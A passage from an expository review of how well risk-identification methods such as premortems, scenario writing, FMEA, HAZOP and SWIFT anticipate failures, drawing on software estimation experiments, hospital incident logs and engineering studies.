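Jørgensen has several explanations and can't choose between them. One is that people may feel more in control of risks they have spent time on. In the Ukrainian experiment, 74% of the developers who did more work on the risks then rated themselves good or very good at building such a system, compared with 64% of the others, although the groups had rated their general skill about equally beforehand. But the Norwegian managers leaned the same way even though they had no influence over the conference, which weakens this explanation. With only 29 managers, though, it's hard to be sure they leaned at all.

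Another possibility is that people judge the total danger by how hard it was to think of the last item. A developer who struggles to find a fourth risk may conclude that there can't be many more. Or a minor last item may make the whole list seem less serious. When the Polish developers with longer lists rated their own entries, 15 of the 25 called their first risk highly severe, and only three said the same of their last. Jørgensen compares this with an experiment in which people held a hand in cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed a little. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

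This might matter for Klein's version of the premortem, in which people take turns reading out reasons for the failure until nobody has any left. If Jørgensen is right, the team hears its weakest reasons last. In experiments, premortems lowered confidence, but the researchers mostly compared them with some other task, whereas Jørgensen compared longer lists with shorter ones. Both results could hold if the first few reasons lower confidence and the next few restore some of it. An experiment that varied the length of a premortem would test this.

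Jørgensen deliberately chose simple systems, so that more thinking was unlikely to reveal an important new risk. His results therefore apply to the stage of a session when people are still adding risks to the list but learning little. The developers also worked alone, knew that nobody would build the system, and estimated straight after listing the risks. In the Ukrainian experiment, the whole task took 10 to 20 minutes. Jørgensen thinks a more rigorous risk analysis might remove the effect, and he still considers thorough risk work essential.

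Jørgensen proposes a different order. The developer first estimates the hours assuming that nothing much goes wrong, then lists the risks, adds the expected extra hours for each, and finishes with an allowance for problems nobody has thought of. Suppose a system would take 150 hours if all went well, with a one-in-two chance that the client will change the requirements, adding 60 hours, and a one-in-five chance of trouble with the email server, adding 40. The estimate becomes 150 + 30 + 8 = 188 hours, and an allowance of 25 for unforeseen problems brings it to 213. Under this procedure, listing another risk can only raise the estimate. Jørgensen had seen experienced project managers work this way but had not yet tested it.

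### Pessimistic scenarios about one's own work

A more vivid picture of failure might improve forecasts even if a list of risks doesn't. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* with students who were predicting when they would finish their own work.

In the first of five experiments, 78 students chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a story of how they would complete it. Some described the best case, some the worst case, and some what they expected to happen. Each student then gave the date they would finish if the story came true and the date they really thought they would finish.

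The realistic stories were much like the best-case ones, with about half a problem each on average, compared with nearly six in the worst-case stories. Students who wrote a worst case said that in those circumstances they would finish most of a day late, but they still predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days early, much the same as the others. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and 20% finished late, which none of them had predicted.

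People may disregard a worst-case scenario written on request because it is too extreme to believe. To test this, the researchers asked 107 other students to describe how they would do an assignment, then to imagine that it hadn't happened that way and write a second version, and later a third. This resembles the start of a premortem but is milder, because nobody told the students that the assignment had failed. The later versions contained more problems, but the students' final predictions followed the first version. On average, they predicted that they would finish 1.8 days before the deadline, and they finished 1.0 days before it. The third version was closer, with an average finish 0.9 days before the deadline.

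In a third experiment, writing the worst case before the best one didn't improve students' predictions, and students who wrote no story made much the same predictions.

In the remaining experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues looked at why people disregard their own pessimistic scenarios. They had 98 students write optimistic or pessimistic stories about filing their tax returns, and told half of each group to make the story plausible. Students made more optimistic predictions after writing a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one, but the plausibility of a pessimistic story made no difference to their predictions. Another 98 students each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer would file. They took the pessimistic stories seriously, expecting those writers to file about 6 days before the deadline, compared with about 22 days for the optimistic stories.

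Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people want to believe they will finish in good time, so they assume they could get round any obstacle. The readers had no such wish, but they also knew less about the writers, which might explain part of the difference.

The outsiders who read the stories didn't forecast reliably either. Among the writers whose real filing dates the researchers could learn, those who wrote a pessimistic story filed about 13 days before the deadline, while their readers had expected 6. Those who wrote an optimistic story filed 11 days before it, while their readers had expected 20. Readers relied too much on the one story they read, whether it was pessimistic or optimistic, so a manager who hears only a colleague's worst case may overreact to it.

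Asking people about their own record worked better. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people predict from a plan and pay little attention to how long similar work took them before. In their fourth study, they asked people when they would finish if they finished at their usual time, and had them write a story, based on past experience, in which this happened. Predictions became more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that the reminder of the usual finishing time could have produced this improvement without the story.

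Jørgensen's results with Vietnamese developers give that doubt some support. The group with the longer lists had spent at least five minutes recalling similar tasks and what went wrong with them, yet still gave lower estimates. They had recalled problems, whereas Buehler's participants had recalled a finishing time, which they could use directly as a forecast.

All these students worked alone on small tasks with fixed deadlines. Newby-Clark and colleagues accept that groups may behave differently, and that companies that go through their scenarios formally and in detail, such as Shell, may too.

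### Talking about risks in a project group

A project can go better even if the forecasts about it stay wrong. In an experiment with 53 project groups, described in *The communicative effect of risk identification on project success*, De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann (2014) found that identifying risks improved project results, both on an objective measure and in the groups' own judgment. They attribute much of the gain to the conversation that the exercise starts among group members.

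The experiment grew out of doubts about risk management as a whole. De Bakker's University of Groningen thesis, *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success*, found hardly any evidence in the existing literature that risk management makes information technology projects more successful. The usual theory treats risk management as a kind of calculation, in which a team finds a risk, judges its size and deals with it. De Bakker thought that this left out the people, and interviewed managers, suppliers and customers from enterprise resource planning projects, which put a company's accounts, stock and orders on one software system. They said that identifying or allocating risks changed what people did, what they expected and how they got on with each other. De Bakker and Boonstra, in *Risk management affecting IS/IT project success through communicative action*, report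 that people sometimes do this deliberately, using risk management to convey messages that influence others' behaviour.

If risk lists help by getting a team to talk about its work, their accuracy matters less than one would think. Suppose someone at a clinic raises the risk of a flood, which never happens. While discussing whether to move the refrigerator nearer the front door, the team discovers that nobody takes in the deliveries. The predicted flood would never occur, but the conversation would still have saved an afternoon's vaccine. However, any useful conversation about the work might have revealed the same gap, so the gain may owe little to discussing risk.

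De Bakker's result is the strongest here on final results, because project quality is closer to what a team wants than lower confidence or a longer risk list. But it is poor evidence of how well teams anticipate failures, since a group can finish with a better project without having foreseen any particular failure.

### Predicting changes to a customs system

Software architects use scenarios to examine how a design will cope with later changes. An architecture is the division of a system into large components and the connections between them. It is expensive to change once programmers have built on it, so architects want to know early which future demands it will handle poorly. *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?* (Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet, 2003) describes a five-step method.

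1. The analysts set a goal. They may want to find the changes that would be hardest to make, to predict the cost of maintenance, or to compare two designs.
2. They describe the architecture, including its links to other systems. The existing documents are often too thin for this, so they also interview the architect.
3. They collect change scenarios, mostly by interviewing the people with a stake in the system. Each is about a sentence long and describes a demand that the present requirements don't include. The analysts discard the unlikely ones.
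4. For each scenario, they work out with the developers which components, and which other systems, somebody would have to alter.
5. They interpret the results. If the goal is to find risks, they multiply each scenario's probability by its cost, and the system's owner decides which products are too high. The owner can then try to prevent the change or soften its effect, choose another architecture, or accept the risk.

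Which scenarios are useful depends on the analyst's goal. Predicting costs requires scenarios that cover the likely changes, including routine ones. An analyst looking for risks needs the difficult changes and loses little by missing many trivial ones, so the share of all later changes covered is the wrong measure for a risk analysis.

For predicting costs, Lassing and colleagues give a formula for the average cost per scenario, where *C* is the cost of each change, *p* its probability and *n* the number of scenarios:

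average cost = (*C*₁*p*₁ + *C*₂*p*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the team has two scenarios, one requiring 100 hours of work and the other 20, each with a 50% chance. The average expected work per scenario is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 hours. If someone adds a third scenario that would take 40 hours and has a 5% chance, the average drops to 62 / 3, or about 21 hours, although the total rises from 60 hours to 62. The total is the safer figure because a manager who looked only at the average would think the outlook had improved when the list grew, much as Jørgensen's developers seem to have felt.

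Lassing and colleagues tried their method on Sagitta 2000/SD, a system that the Dutch customs service was developing to process large companies' import declarations. Development took more than 60 person-years. The system depended on separate systems to receive the declarations, send out the replies and control the flow of work, and on shared databases of customers, licences and tariffs. Different departments owned these systems and databases, so a new rule about licences could require changes in several departments at once. The analysts were looking for this sort of change in 1999 when they asked the people involved what might change.

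Two years later, when the system was in use, the analysts collected all 117 change requests submitted since and compared them with the scenarios. They concluded that how a system develops remains largely unpredictable. They also found that some decisions that made the system easy or hard to change did not appear in the documents, and that some changes affected components whose complexity was unavoidable and could not be seen at the level of the architecture. A team can therefore foresee a change correctly and still be wrong about how much trouble it will cause. Jørgensen's Polish developers made the same kind of mistake with the databases.

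They mainly suggest that analysts openly challenge the system's initial requirements. Asking people what might change later probably leads them to assume the current specification is right and think about additions to it. Staff at the clinic would think of "a second refrigerator" before "we were wrong about the temperature limit".

As far as Lassing and colleagues knew, this was the first study to follow such an analysis over time. It covers only one system for two years, so some of the changes that people predicted in 1999 may not have happened by then. The analysts also assessed their own work, although they did not do so leniently.

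In *An experiment on creating scenario profiles for software change*, Bengtsson and Bosch (2000) compared sets of scenarios written by individuals with sets written by groups. Groups whose members had prepared beforehand did best, while unprepared groups did no better than individuals. This supports having people write silently at the start of a premortem. However, a list that scored better in the experiment might still miss most of the changes a client asks for years later.

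### Futures that add up to more than 1

Forecasters who write scenarios for a country or an industry often have to say how likely each one is, and working through the scenarios can make those estimates worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of how well specialists predict political and economic events, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. The exercise led them to give too much probability to too many futures, so that the total came to more than 1. The experts most affected were those who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories. They were otherwise the better forecasters, but they seem to have done worse here because they were willing to take each story seriously.

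For example, suppose the clinic's team wants to know whether the text-message alarm will last ten years. It estimates a 70% chance that it will and a 30% chance that something will end it before then. The team then writes three stories about what ends it: the mobile operator closes the network, the clinic moves to a basement with no signal, or the supplier goes out of business. Each story covers only cases where its event is the first to end the alarm, so the stories don't overlap. The members discuss the stories one at a time and estimate the probability of each.

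| Future | Before the stories | After the stories | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network closes first | | 20% | 17% |
| Clinic moves first | | 15% | 12.5% |
| Supplier fails first | | 15% | 12.5% |
| Something else ends it first | | 5% | 4% |
| Something ends it (total) | 30% | 55% | 46% |
| Alarm survives | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

Only one of these futures can happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they now add up to 120%. Each story gave the members a reason to think that future likely, and they took only 5 points from the others to make room for it. Dividing every figure by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but the estimated chance that the alarm will fail has still risen from 30% to 46% without anyone learning anything new about the network, the building or the supplier.

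This can change a decision. If losing the alarm would cost €1,000 in spoiled vaccine, a 30% chance of losing it means an expected loss of €300, so a €400 backup siren isn't worth buying. At 46%, the expected loss is about €460, and the siren looks sensible.

The higher figure may be more accurate, since people who have never thought about the supplier may well have started too low, and the stories could have corrected that. A total above 1 proves only that the figures can't all be right. Only a comparison of many such forecasts with actual outcomes would show whether the first guess or the rescaled one tends to be closer.

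### Why the results conflict

Jørgensen's developers became more optimistic when they listed more risks, while Tetlock's experts gave more weight to possibilities when they imagined more of them. The difference probably comes from how each group had to answer. The developers listed their risks and then estimated one overall figure by intuition, which the last and least serious risks could pull down. The experts judged each scenario separately, so each one could add to the total. Jørgensen's remedy, adding up the cost of each risk, could therefore produce the same inflation that Tetlock found. That may do little harm in software, where developers' estimates are usually too low already, but planners in fields where people already overestimate risks have more reason to be careful.

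Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed in earlier research that people became less confident when they had to write alternative scenarios themselves, and more confident when a researcher supplied them. The scenarios had no consistent effect on accuracy. They improved predictions in one study, worsened them in another and made no difference in two more. A consultant who gives managers finished scenarios may therefore make them more confident.

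Imagining an unwelcome result has shifted people's forecasts of presidential elections and of their own job searches. It didn't shift the students' forecasts of their assignments, perhaps because they believed they controlled the outcome. If that is right, failure stories will help least with the people running the project, whom managers usually ask for forecasts.

Describing worst cases didn't help the students finish sooner either, while De Bakker's project groups did produce better work. The tasks were too different for a clean comparison, but it may matter that the students had nobody to talk to. A nurse who writes "out-of-date phone number" on a private list may still believe that the alarm will work. If she reads it out to the colleague who keeps the staff directory, he can correct the number that afternoon, whatever either of them thinks the odds of failure are.

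## Failure lists checked against recorded incidents

Hospitals can check more easily than De Bakker's project groups whether the risks a team names occur, because they run the same process thousands of times and ask staff to report errors and near misses (errors that someone caught, or that did no harm by luck). Researchers can then compare a team's FMEA with the log and measure how many of the reported errors and near misses it included.

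If the incidents happened before the team made its list, team members may remember some of them, and the count then reflects their memory as well as their foresight. Of four hospital studies, only one, from Germany, collected its incidents after the team had finished its list.

### Missed antibiotic doses

The two teams in the study by Shebl and colleagues worked at two teaching hospitals in the same English trust. In 2009 each team separately reviewed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched the trust's database for incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 involving either drug, and 22 remained after they excluded groups such as children and dialysis patients.

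The two lists together covered 13 of those 22. Of the nine they missed, two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. The other seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the log, which neither team had listed.

The teams understood the process well enough. One of the researchers shadowed pharmacists for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and drew a flowchart with the same main steps as the teams' own. The teams knew that a nurse gives each dose, but they didn't list the possibility that a nurse might not give one. A consultant who had not taken part noticed other failures missing from the lists, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight. Only three of the 56 colleagues the researchers approached sent comments, so the lists may have had other gaps.

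The 59% figure is generous because all the incidents came before the FMEAs. People in the same hospitals had already reported the omitted doses, and a team can hardly expect to do better with failures that nobody has seen yet. The figure also combines both teams' lists, and one team alone would probably have covered less, since different teams often list different failures. With only 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%.

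### Delays in lung radiotherapy

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, made the same comparison at an English cancer centre that treats about 350 lung cancer patients a year with radiotherapy. Gilmore, a physicist, drafted 34 failure modes from old risk assessments and his own knowledge of the process. A team of seven oncologists, physicists and radiographers scored them, removed two and added four. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time.

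Between April 2017 and March 2019 the centre treated 750 patients with the technique, and staff reported 38 incidents. The list covered 25 of them (66%). The other 13 were:

- six delays
- three problems with appointment times
- two weekly images that nobody took
- one patient whom nobody told that the aim of the treatment had changed
- one software fault that produced an unusable treatment plan, which the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable

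Gilmore and Rowbottom think their team discussed what staff might do wrong but neglected what they might do late or not at all. At least nine of the 13 misses at the cancer centre were omissions or delays. The antibiotic teams had the same problem, and seven of their nine misses were omissions.

The study doesn't date the FMEA. It used the log to check a finished list, but the service had been running since April 2017, so most of the incidents probably happened before the list was written. Staff may have had some of them in mind when they wrote it.

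The log had gaps too. Physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports, so a doctor's error was recorded only if somebody else noticed it. The team was worried about oncologists outlining a tumour slightly wrong, which a colleague without medical training would find hard to spot. Such errors could be common and never appear in the log.

The number of failure modes the team listed for each step was also a poor predictor of where incidents would occur. Seven of the incidents arose when a doctor decided to treat a patient and filled in the request, a step for which the team had listed only two failure modes.

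### One miss rate, two denominators

*Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) examined the planning of a precise, high-dose kind of radiotherapy at a Seattle department. The team listed 63 failure modes in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The list covered 20 of the 33 relevant near misses (61%) in the department's log, which had been running for two and a half years. The near misses happened before the comparison, and probably before the FMEA.

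The FMEA missed 13 of the 33 logged incidents, or 39%, but Yang and colleagues report that it missed 17% of failures. They divided the 13 by 76, the number of items on the list and in the log combined. That lowers the miss rate whenever a team adds an entry, even if the failure never happens. Adding 100 useless failure modes would have cut the rate from 17% to 7% without the list covering another incident. The German study below makes the opposite mistake, citing the FMEA as having found 13 of the 33 incidents when it found 20.

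The 13 missed events scored lower for severity than the listed ones (p = 0.02), but the scores may not be reliable enough for this to be reassuring. An earlier conference abstract on the same study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that the department had rated three of the 13 as severe or critical in its own log.

### The German list and the reports that followed

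Kornek and colleagues in Erlangen finished their list of 23 failure modes before they opened a reporting system in September 2022, so theirs is the only one of the four studies that tests prediction in the ordinary sense. Its 68% looks like the best result.

The list's coverage depends heavily on one failure mode. Of the 91 matching reports, 68 were about a healthy organ near the tumour that a doctor had left out of the plan, mislabelled or outlined wrongly. Excluding those, the list covered 23 of the other 65 reports, or 35%. The next two most frequent failures were a wrongly outlined target, with 11 reports, and a second record for a returning patient, with seven. The department added both to the list afterwards, along with 14 others.

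The list did well on the worst incidents, covering five of the six adverse events. It covered 17 of the 31 near misses, but 14 of those were again cases of a missing or wrongly drawn organ. It covered only three of the 17 near misses of other kinds.

How staff reported incidents also affects the figures. The screen showed the listed failure modes as buttons, so a reporter in doubt could easily press one that roughly fitted. But when there were too many buttons, hurried staff skipped them and opened a new issue, and a safety officer had to reassign those reports by hand. The department also set aside 171 of the 304 reports, mostly because they involved no risk of a wrong dose of radiation, so many of the delays and scheduling problems that the English team missed would not have counted against the German one.

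| Study | Process | When the incidents happened | Incidents covered | Coverage | Main failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | Before the FMEA | 13 of 22 | 59% | Omitted doses |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of high-dose radiotherapy | Before the comparison | 20 of 33 | 61% | Mostly lower-severity events |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | Probably mostly before the FMEA | 25 of 38 | 66% | Delays, appointments |
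| Kornek and colleagues | General radiotherapy | After the FMEA | 91 of 133 | 68% | Wrong outlines, duplicate records |

The four percentages are similar, but the evidence behind them is too weak for that similarity to mean much. Three come from a few dozen incidents each, and the fourth would be half as large without a single lucky entry. In all four cases, though, experienced staff who carefully went through a process they work in every day left out roughly a third or more of what their colleagues reported.

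### What an unobserved entry proves

In Seattle, 43 of the 63 entries were unobserved, in addition to the 12 in Erlangen. Simple probability shows that the absence of any one of these failures from a log proves little about it.

Suppose a failure happens at random at an average rate of λ times a month, and staff report every case. The chance of seeing none in *t* months is

P(none) = e^(−λ*t*)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with silence at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05. Then λ*t* is about 3, and over 15 months

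λ = 3 / 15 = 0.2 a month

or one failure every five months. So an entry with no reports in 15 months could still describe something that happens twice a year. A failure at that rate has an 8% chance of staying out of the log for the whole period.

The limit is higher in practice because staff don't report every case. If they report a fraction *r* of cases, it becomes 3 / (15*r*). Shebl and colleagues cite estimates that nurses report between 25% and 63% of medication errors, and a comparison in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. Fifteen months without a report is compatible with a failure that happens almost once a month if staff report 25% of cases, and more than three times a month if they report 6%.

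Kornek and colleagues had rated eight of the 12 entries with no reported incidents as happening once a year or less. If each of the eight happened once a year, the department should have seen about ten cases in total over the 15 months, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. So either these failures are much rarer than once a year, or staff weren't reporting them. The same formula, applied to all 12 as a group, gives an average rate of less than one failure per entry every five years, if reporting was complete.

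The remaining four silent entries were rated higher, at several times a year or more. A failure that happens three times a year has about a 2% chance of not occurring in 15 months. The team probably overrated at least some of these entries, unless the safeguards had improved or nobody reported the failures. Kornek and colleagues say they can't distinguish good prevention from poor reporting with their data.

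A good reason to keep the other entries without a matching incident is that rare, severe failures seldom reach a log. An accident that happens once in 50 years in a department has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in any 15-month log, but it still belongs on the list if it would kill somebody. None of the 38 incidents at the English cancer centre harmed a patient, so a team that wrote its list from the log would have included no fatal failures. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their 43 unmatched entries, arguing that a log alone leaves out many errors that could be serious.

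This argument applies to every entry, including those a team added as padding. A meteorite strike on the treatment room, for example, is also rare and severe. A single department can't realistically settle the matter from its own records, because showing that a failure happens less than once in ten years would take 30 years of complete records without a case. Fifteen similar departments could do it together in two years if they all reported every case.

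An easier check is to look for the failure's early stages. Before a radiographer treats the wrong patient, staff should have called in the wrong patient many times and caught the mistake at the identity check. If they report those occasions, the entry has support even if the accident has never happened. According to its *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 by reviewing the events that power plants report and ranking those most likely to lead to severe damage to the reactor core.

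### Likelihood and severity scores

Teams also score each failure on their list, and the logs allow a rough check on those scores. At the English trust, the teams thought most of the failures would happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. One failure that the teams expected every three or four days was listed as "rare" in the database.

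Under-reporting could explain the whole gap, even though the teams appear to have exaggerated. In another study that Shebl and colleagues cite, voluntary reports picked up only 1% of prescribing errors. If the same rate applied here, an error that staff reported once a year would happen about 100 times a year, or once every three or four days.

The severity ratings also differed. The teams mostly gave scores of 5 to 7 out of 10, whereas every matching report in the database was marked "no harm" or "minor harm". Reporters rate what happened to the patient, but teams have to imagine what could happen, so teams that consider the worst case will seem to exaggerate severity when their scores are compared with incident reports.

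Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the teams' scores and those in the database, with coefficients of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for likelihood. A coefficient as high as 0.77 would fall short of significance only if there were about seven pairs of scores or fewer, and a test on so few pairs could have detected little except near-perfect agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence that the teams' scores were wrong and no evidence that they were right.

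The Erlangen experts made the opposite error, underestimating how often a failure they had foreseen would happen. They expected a missing or wrongly drawn organ several times a year, but staff reported it 68 times in 15 months, or between four and five times a month. After ten months of reports, the researchers' statistical test justified raising the occurrence score from 3 to 4. No other entry had enough reports to change its score.

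At the English cancer centre, the team predicted one trivial error far more often than it was reported. They expected radiographers to position a patient slightly wrong, by less than 5 mm, in 2% to 5% of cases. Even with only one positioning per patient, 750 patients would give between 15 and 38 such errors. But five other failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 matching reports, which leaves at most seven for this error and everything else on the list. Radiographers probably correct small shifts without reporting them.

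### The flaw in multiplying ranks

The risk priority number would be flawed even if its scores were accurate, because it multiplies three ranks. Ranks put failures in order, but an 8 for severity isn't twice as bad as a 4, and the gap between 2 and 3 needn't equal the gap between 8 and 9. The product therefore looks exact but has no clear meaning.

Shebl and colleagues give a simple example, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles:

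| Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Risk priority number | After adding 1 to severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

A mild, frequent failure and a severe, infrequent one receive the same number. If the team then rates both slightly worse, the mild one's number rises by 64 points and the severe one's by 24.

The trust's likelihood scale shows why the arithmetic fails. A score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. An increase from 5 to 8 means a failure is six times as frequent, but it raises the risk priority number by 60%. An increase from 8 to 9 means a failure is more than eight times as frequent, but it raises the number by only 12.5%.

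The product also takes only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, and the second-highest is 900. A team can reach 60, 72 or 120 in 24 different ways each, so a rule such as "deal with everything above 100" would treat quite different failures alike.

At the English cancer centre, treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity but only 2 each for likelihood and detectability, because staff check identity twice and take an image before the beam goes on. The product, 40, ranked 31st of 36. Coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't necessary ranked first with 400 (5 × 8 × 10), and the small positioning errors ranked fourth with 252. A missed weekly image, added to the list later, scored 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and also ranked above treating the wrong patient.

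If each step on the scales multiplied the underlying risk by about the same factor, it would be right to add the scores, as one adds logarithms. The wrong patient would then get 14 and the missed image 12, reversing their order. But the steps on real scales are too uneven for adding to be reliable either.

Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer not to multiply the scores. They subtract 1 from each and write the results side by side, so the wrong-patient failure becomes 911, meaning very severe, unlikely and easy to catch. Only four failure modes appear in the top ten under both this system and multiplication. The code keeps information that multiplying loses, but sorting by it puts every failure of severity 9 above every failure of severity 8, however unlikely the more severe one is. Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams needn't turn potential failures into numbers at all.

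This affects what the team does next, but not how much of the log a list covers. A hospital with time to fix only the top ten failures on its list would have worked on breathing exercises and left the identity check alone.

### A distillation plant and 69 industrial incidents

Engineering has fewer tests of this kind, and they are older. The most detailed is a Danish study, *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982). Taylor, Hansen and colleagues applied several methods to a unit for separating methanol from another chemical while the company was designing it, and then watched what went wrong when the plant started up. By the end they knew of about 200 significant hazards that someone could in principle have found on the drawings.

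HAZOP found 35% of them. Adding an action error analysis raised the share to 99%. In that analysis, the team goes through the operating procedure and asks what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, not at all or on the wrong object. The HAZOP was done before the operating procedures existed, and the method suits plants that run steadily better than plants that go through a sequence of steps. It therefore overlooked many cases in which somebody opened a valve by mistake or left one open from the step before. The prompts "too late" and "not at all" might also have led the hospital teams to identify delays and omitted doses.

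About 20 more problems were found only during final checks and start-up, which lowers the share found by all the desk work to about 90%. Some were hard to foresee from a drawing. Waves in a tank made a pump switch on and off, and a drain pointed so that hot water would splash the operator. Engineers looked at one valve several times before anyone noticed it was the wrong way round.

A much more serious problem was that a single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time, even when the vessel was full of boiling methanol. The team had noticed this earlier, but somebody recorded it ambiguously and a partial fix made it seem settled, so nobody re-examined the fix until the last days of testing. The team had also foreseen that the condenser could freeze and block. They judged this not to be serious, but it happened more often than they expected.

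The 90% is not comparable with the hospitals' figure of about 60%, because Taylor and colleagues counted hazards, not accidents, and most of the 200 hazards came from the methods they were testing. They wrote immediately after start-up and said that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked. Any hazard that surfaced later would lower HAZOP's 35%. They also estimated that about 90% of the listed hazards still looked significant once the plant was built. That share is far higher than for the hospital lists, but an engineer's opinion that a hazard is real is much easier to obtain than an incident report.

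In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each incident, they judged whether HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified the contributing factors. They judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information factors. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the state of the plant were the hardest to identify.

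These estimates of what a good team could have found were made by people who already knew what had happened, so a real team would probably have found less. Still, 55% is close to the hospital results, despite coming from a different industry. Suokas's earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), compared HAZOP with actual accidents and traced many of the omissions to the search itself, which relies more on judgement than on a fixed procedure.

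Accident investigations can't show what share of failures reviews anticipate, because investigations start with failures that happened. They do show that formal reviews in regulated plants can miss hazards. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on US Chemical Safety Board cases in which reviews had left hazards undetected or underestimated.

Few published studies seem to compare a manufactured product's FMEA with its later failures in use. This is surprising, because car makers and the armed forces have long used FMEA, and manufacturers could make the comparison from warranty claims.

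### How far hospitals can stand in for technical design

The hospital teams were examining existing services with colleagues who did the work every week, and in three of the four studies they could have remembered incidents from the log. A team designing something new lacks that experience, so its coverage may well be lower than 60%. The difference should be smaller if the design is a modest change to an older product, because the old product's failures are known.

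In the Finnish figures, physical failures appear about twice as easy to foresee as failures of management and information, and much of what the hospital teams missed was organisational. An FMEA might therefore do considerably better on a pump or a bracket, which can break in only a few ways that engineers can test, than it did on a hospital ward. The hospital figures are a better guide to designs that, like the distillation plant, depend on software, operators and maintenance.

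Technical systems would also allow a cleaner test, because machines can record their own faults. A hospital log depends on whether a nurse decides to fill in a form, which is why so many of the results above have two explanations. Kornek and colleagues want to move radiotherapy toward automatic recording by having software count, for example, how often doctors finish their outlines on time. With counts like that, a failure's absence from the log would be much stronger evidence that it is rare.

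## Different teams and methods applied to the same system

A team designing something new has no incident log to check its list of possible failures against, but it can ask a second team to study the same drawings before anything is built. If both teams know the work and their lists have only a few entries in common, neither list is complete, because each lacks most of what the other contains.

This reasoning works only if the entries are real. If a second team at the clinic filled its list with earthquakes and burglars, the first team's list would wrongly look incomplete. Very different lists show that at least one team missed something, but identical lists may have the same gaps. Researchers call agreement between teams reliability, and agreement between a list and what really goes wrong validity. If two clinic teams both listed the dead battery but forgot the spam filter that blocked the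 message, their lists would be reliable but would miss the actual failure.

### SWIFT and FMEA in one blood-thinning service

Potts and colleagues ran their two workshops in a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients visit a clinic every six to eight weeks for a blood test, and a pharmacist decides the next dose. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups met on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

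| | SWIFT list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |
| Total risks | 61 | 72 |

More than half of the risks on the SWIFT group's list had no match at all on the FMEA group's list, and vice versa. Agreement varied by task. For the blood test itself, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five and the FMEA group listed 13, and none fully matched.

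The groups also differed on which risks were worst. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further work. None fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match. The SWIFT group chose three risks as the most important, two of which were on the FMEA list but without a high rating. Yet nine of the ten participants said their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

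It's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the methods. Only one group used each method, the groups had different members, and the FMEA group had about three times as long. The facilitators ran the FMEA session after the SWIFT session and may have carried over ideas from it, which would have made the lists more alike.

Both lists also overlapped little with what the service already knew from root cause analyses (investigations that trace an incident back to its causes), staff interviews and the minutes of its governance board. Those sources identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but both groups largely left it out. Neither group mentioned needle safety or the chance that the electronic record might differ from the paper record the patient carries.

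Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram. It showed only the tasks under the service's control, but the root cause analyses and interviews indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients move between services. Giving both groups the same diagram made the comparison fairer, but it also made both likely to miss those risks.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists use a simple calculation, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch 50 fish, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 40 fish they catch carry a mark, the first catch apparently included a quarter of the fish, so the lake holds about 200. Two risk lists can stand in for the two catches:

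total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap

For the warfarin service, the overlap is about 23 if a partial match counts as half (16 + 14 ÷ 2). The SWIFT group therefore found 23 of the FMEA group's 72 risks, or 32%. If it found 32% of all the risks, its 61 entries imply a total of

(61 × 72) ÷ 23 ≈ 191

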